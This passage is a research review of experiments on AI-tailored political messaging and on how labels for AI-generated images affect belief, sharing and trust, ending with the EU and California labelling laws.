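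This is good evidence against a dramatic effect of tailoring, but it doesn't contradict the 2023 study. The experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more. A 70% advantage over a message that moves people by 2.5 points is only 1.75 points, so the experiments could have missed an advantage as large as the one Tappin and colleagues found. The tailoring also differed. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize each message in a sentence, they found that the tailored and generic messages made much the same arguments in different ways. Their tailoring relied on GPT-4's guesses about what would appeal to each reader, whereas the 2023 study used a model trained on thousands of people's measured reactions to different advertisements.

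The evidence for tailoring comes mainly from messages matched to personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that matching political advertisements to people's personalities made them slightly but consistently more persuasive across four studies, and concludes that off-the-shelf generative AI can automate the technique. A simulation based on the results suggests that a typical improvement in the match would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000, enough to matter in a close election. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that personality-matched advertisements were also more persuasive in three further studies. The advantage persisted when a pop-up warned people about the targeting, which weakens the case for rules that rely on disclosure.

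However, the simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate an advertisement above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale, and Carrella and colleagues also relied on people's ratings of how persuasive the advertisements were. Someone can find an advertisement convincing without changing their opinion of the policy. Bai and colleagues make this point about earlier research on AI-written messages, and it resembles the distinction between believing a video and agreeing with it. The experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts and by Argyle and colleagues measured policy attitudes, so they are better evidence of whether tailoring changes minds. But both used GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models available in late 2026. A newer model might be better at working out which argument matters to a particular person, and a campaign could train it on the results of pretests like those in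 the 2023 study.

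## Labels for AI-generated media

Image generators can produce realistic pictures of events that never happened about as easily as language models produce text. Technology companies and governments have mostly responded with labels, which leave an image online but add a note about it. Wittenberg's research compares labels about how an image was made with labels about whether it could mislead people.

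### The 2023 policy brief

In late November 2023, between their two labelling experiments, Wittenberg, Epstein, Berinsky and Rand published *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, an MIT policy brief. They acknowledged that there was little direct evidence on AI labels, and argued by analogy from fact-checking labels, which make people less likely to believe or share false posts.

They mainly recommended that companies and lawmakers decide what a label is for before designing it. A process-based label tells viewers how someone made the content, for example with AI, without judging it. A harm-based label (the brief calls the aim "impact-based") warns that content may mislead, whatever tools its maker used. The two kinds of label apply to different content. Using AI to remove strangers from a family photo misleads hardly anyone, while splicing real footage with ordinary editing software can give a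 false impression.

The authors wanted process-based labels to sound neutral and not to affect how prominently a platform shows a post, since many of the labelled posts would be harmless. Harm-based labels could sound negative, and platforms could also show those posts to fewer people. Most calls for labelling come from a fear of deception, but the authors also saw practical advantages in process-based labels. A platform may find it easier to establish how an image was made than whether a claim is true, and people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral label.

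For the wording of labels, they drew on a survey that Epstein and Rand had run with two other researchers, covering more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Eastwood reports in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* that respondents associated "AI generated" with content made using AI, and "manipulated" and "deepfake" with misleading content, whether or not it was made using AI. Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, so a label that works in English can fail when translated.

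The authors also expected practical problems. Platforms that rely on creators to disclose their use of AI will miss the people most intent on deceiving. Detection software gives only probabilities and can miss new kinds of fakes. The authors saw more promise in a digitally signed record of a file's origin, added when someone creates the file, which governments could require. But taking a screenshot removes this record, as Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*.

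Even accurate labels could have side effects. Viewers might begin to doubt genuine content, or see so many labels that they stop noticing them. They might also assume that anything without a label is real, which the authors called an "implied authenticity effect". Earlier research on fact-checks had found a similar effect, in which warnings on some false headlines made those without warnings seem more accurate.

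### Two experiments on label wording

For *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg and colleagues used AI-generated images that had circulated online and that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The labels were small banners below the image. Respondents rated how much they believed the post's claim and how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, or to look for more information.

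In the first experiment, with 3,223 people in October 2023, the team tested four labels modelled on policy language and on labels already in use:

- "AI-Generated", for media made using artificial intelligence
- "Artificial", for content that someone had edited or digitally altered
- "Manipulated", for media that someone had altered, manipulated or fabricated
- "False", for media that independent fact-checkers had reviewed

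The 0.21 SD fall in belief is an average across these four labels. "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 SD [−0.24, −0.03], "False" by 0.23 [−0.33, −0.12] and "Manipulated" by 0.27 [−0.37, −0.16]. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant, but the difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" was not. Because the labels differed in several ways, the experiment could not show which part of the wording mattered.

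The second experiment, in December 2023, addressed this with 4,356 new respondents and 29 posts. The team independently varied the labels' information about how the image was made and whether it "could mislead people". The table shows the change in belief for each combination, compared with no label. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the average effects in the paper.

| Information about the process | No warning | Warning that the image could mislead |
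|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (control group) | ≈ −0.21 SD |
| Edited or digitally altered | ≈ −0.17 SD | −0.28 SD |
| Generated using AI | ≈ −0.23 SD | −0.34 SD |

Across all five labels, belief fell by 0.25 SD [−0.33, −0.17]. The image's credibility, which the team measured only in this experiment, fell by 0.34 SD [−0.42, −0.26].

The plain AI label did about as well here as the plain warning. Harm-based labels seemed to reduce belief more in the first experiment, but that result probably depends on strong words like "manipulated", since "could mislead" is a milder claim.

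The label with both pieces of information lowered belief most, but not by as much as its parts would suggest. If their effects simply added up, the combined label would have given

−0.23 + (−0.21) = −0.44 SD

Together, the AI label and the warning had an effect of −0.34 SD, which is 0.10 SD weaker than the sum of their separate effects. The 95% interval for this shortfall runs from −0.04 to 0.25. Because the interval includes zero, the two effects may add up. But if the true shortfall were near 0.25, adding the warning to the AI label would have no further effect.

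The results for image credibility are clearer. The second piece of information added less than it would have alone, with a shortfall of 0.19 SD [0.05, 0.33], an interval that excludes zero. One likely reason is that when viewers already think an image is fake, their trust in it cannot fall much further.

Adding the warning to the AI label produced a gain of about 0.11 SD, which is the relevant figure for a platform choosing between labels. With 726 people in each group, the margin of error for comparing two groups is about 0.10 SD, so the combined label is probably better, though perhaps only slightly.

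### Why sharing barely changed

The labels had less effect on how people said they would engage with a post. The table shows these effects in standard deviations.

| Intention | All labels, Exp. 1 | "AI-Generated", Exp. 1 | All labels, Exp. 2 | "AI-Generated", Exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Like | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Comment or reply | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
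| Look for more information | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

The "AI-Generated" label has no statistically significant effects. For all labels together, every effect is significant except the one on commenting. But many of the second experiment's results for individual labels lose significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

Wittenberg and colleagues note that people also engage with posts because they find them entertaining or personally relevant. Someone who learns that a picture of Joe Biden converting to Buddhism is fake may still want to show it to friends as a joke.

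The evidence that AI labels affect sharing less than other labels do comes mainly from the first experiment. If its groups were about equal in size, the other three labels had an average effect of about −0.19 SD on sharing intentions, which is outside the interval for "AI-Generated" (−0.15 to 0.08). In the second experiment, the other four labels had an average effect of about −0.12 SD, which is within the AI label's interval (−0.18 to 0.04), so the AI label may have worked as well as the others.

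The weak effect on sharing may suit a company that only wants to inform people about an image's origin. The authors concluded that information about how an image was made may not be enough to discourage the spread of misinformation, and that harm-based or combined labels may work better for AI-generated misinformation.

Respondents also rated the labels, and found "AI-Generated" much more helpful than "Misleading" for understanding how the image was made (by 0.65 SD). In the second experiment, they also found it more helpful for judging whether the content was true (by 0.21 SD), although it contained no information about that. They seem to have taken "AI-Generated" as a sign of falsehood, an inference that was always correct in these experiments because every post was misleading.

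### How far the results apply outside the survey

Wittenberg and colleagues listed their reliance on self-reported engagement among the study's main limitations, and research on real behaviour suggests that this limitation matters. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labelling under EU law, cites two studies reporting that engagement can decline when content carries an AI label. One of them, *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024), examined TikTok posts before and after the company made disclosure mandatory, and also included online experiments. The before-and-after comparison could also reflect other changes on the platform, but AI labels may still put people off ordinary posts more than Wittenberg's respondents suggested.

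Some respondents admitted that they had missed the label at first, even though they saw only one post. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photo or a matching AI image, which was labeled for some readers. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and people were poor at recalling the picture's source. A label could easily have less effect in a real feed than in a survey.

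Labels also reduced belief in a later study of Germans who each saw several posts. In April 2025, for *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, half with genuine photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. An "AI-generated" label reduced belief that the event in the post had happened by 0.27 SD [−0.42, −0.13], and a "Misleading" label reduced it by 0.28 [−0.39, −0.17]. These similar effects are little evidence of how process-based and harm-based labels differ, because the text of the "Misleading" label also mentioned AI and so combined the two types.

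In the two experiments in *It Works When It Works*, by contrast, AI labels on political images made people think that humans had been less involved in creating them, but did not affect how true people thought the images were or how likely they were to engage with them. The choice of images or the wording of the questions may explain why these results differ from the others. Either way, platforms cannot count on labels to reduce belief by 0.2 or 0.3 SD every time.

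Wittenberg and her coauthors measured belief only once, minutes after the label appeared, so they could not test whether its effect fades or whether people tire of seeing labels. For ethical reasons they also left out images that seemed especially persuasive or harmful, such as those about active conflicts or containing serious accusations of misconduct, even though these are the images on which platforms most need labels to work.

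### Labels on true content

Platforms that label everything made with AI will also label true posts. If people treat "AI-generated" as "false", some of the fall in belief that Wittenberg measured would be harmful, and later experiments suggest that it is. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two survey experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

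Höltervennhoff and colleagues studied how people use labels by asking 1,354 participants in the United States and the EU to judge 24 posts, which paired true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. When a false claim came with an AI image, people rejected it 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But people who saw labels in the experiment were also more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to accept false claims with human-made ones.

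The researchers summarised people's ability to tell true from false with a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of true claims judged true) − z(share of false claims judged true)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, and a d′ of zero means that people cannot tell true from false. Sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. This small difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it is weak evidence that labels made people worse judges overall. The pattern across types of post is stronger evidence that people used the label as a shortcut. However, the researchers had told participants to look for false claims and explained the labels beforehand, which may have encouraged participants to rely on the labels.

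Labels cause similar problems with text. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found, in two experiments in the United States and Britain, that the label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision. The effect was a third of that of labelling headlines "False". ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment with 433 people in which AI labels lowered trust in true posts about food safety and disease but raised it in false ones, an increase that a general suspicion of AI would not explain.

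Meta, where Wittenberg later went to work, found that users could take even a process-based label as an accusation. In 2024 it began labeling photos "Made with AI", and people complained when the label appeared on photos with minor edits. Leibowicz (2024) reports in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* that the company changed the label to "AI Info".

### Trust in unlabelled images

Wittenberg and her coauthors raised the possibility of an implied authenticity effect but could not test it, because nobody in their experiments saw labelled and unlabelled posts together. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for it in their German study by labelling only three of the six AI images that each person in the label groups saw. The unlabelled images seemed slightly more authentic to these people than to people who saw no labels, by 0.057 SD [0.014, 0.100].

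Most of this increase may have been harmless or even useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, perceived authenticity rose by 0.024 for genuine photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and only the first increase was statistically significant. The study was too small to show whether the two increases really differ. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, but *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this effect.

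A rough calculation shows when the cost would outweigh the benefit. In the German study, a label made an AI image seem less authentic by about 0.09 points on the same scale, and seeing labels elsewhere made an unlabelled one seem more authentic by about 0.01. If a platform labels a share p of its fakes,

average change for fakes = −0.09 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

In this calculation, labelling reduces average trust in fakes once the platform labels more than 10% of them. But trust in unlabelled fakes might rise more on a platform that seems to label nearly all fakes, because people would see a missing label as stronger evidence that something is real. The average also counts all fakes as equally harmful, although those that escape labelling may come from the people who worked hardest to deceive.

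### Labels and persuasion

Wittenberg's labeling experiments measured belief in a post's claims, not political attitudes, so they don't show that labels make a message less persuasive. In her video research, a 1 SD difference in belief was associated with a difference of at most about 0.3 SD in attitudes. If the same relationship held for labeled posts, a label that lowered belief by 0.25 SD would reduce persuasion by less than 0.08 SD. The reduction could be much larger for a fake image that serves as evidence of wrongdoing.

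Labels may have almost no effect on how persuasive written arguments are. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans on messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points, and it made no difference whether a label attributed them to AI or to a human expert, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief does not explain the result.

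### Labelling laws in the EU and California

Lawmakers have acted before researchers have settled these questions. The EU's AI Act requires labels on publicly available AI-generated media, particularly deepfakes, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues. The EU's transparency rules and the first phase of California's took effect at the start of August 2026, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*. California's AI Transparency Act covers both visible disclosures and data embedded in the file, and a 2025 amendment added requirements for large online platforms and makers of recording devices. The California law originally applied only to providers of AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. A later law removed that threshold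 on 30 September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Both jurisdictions mainly require process-based disclosures.
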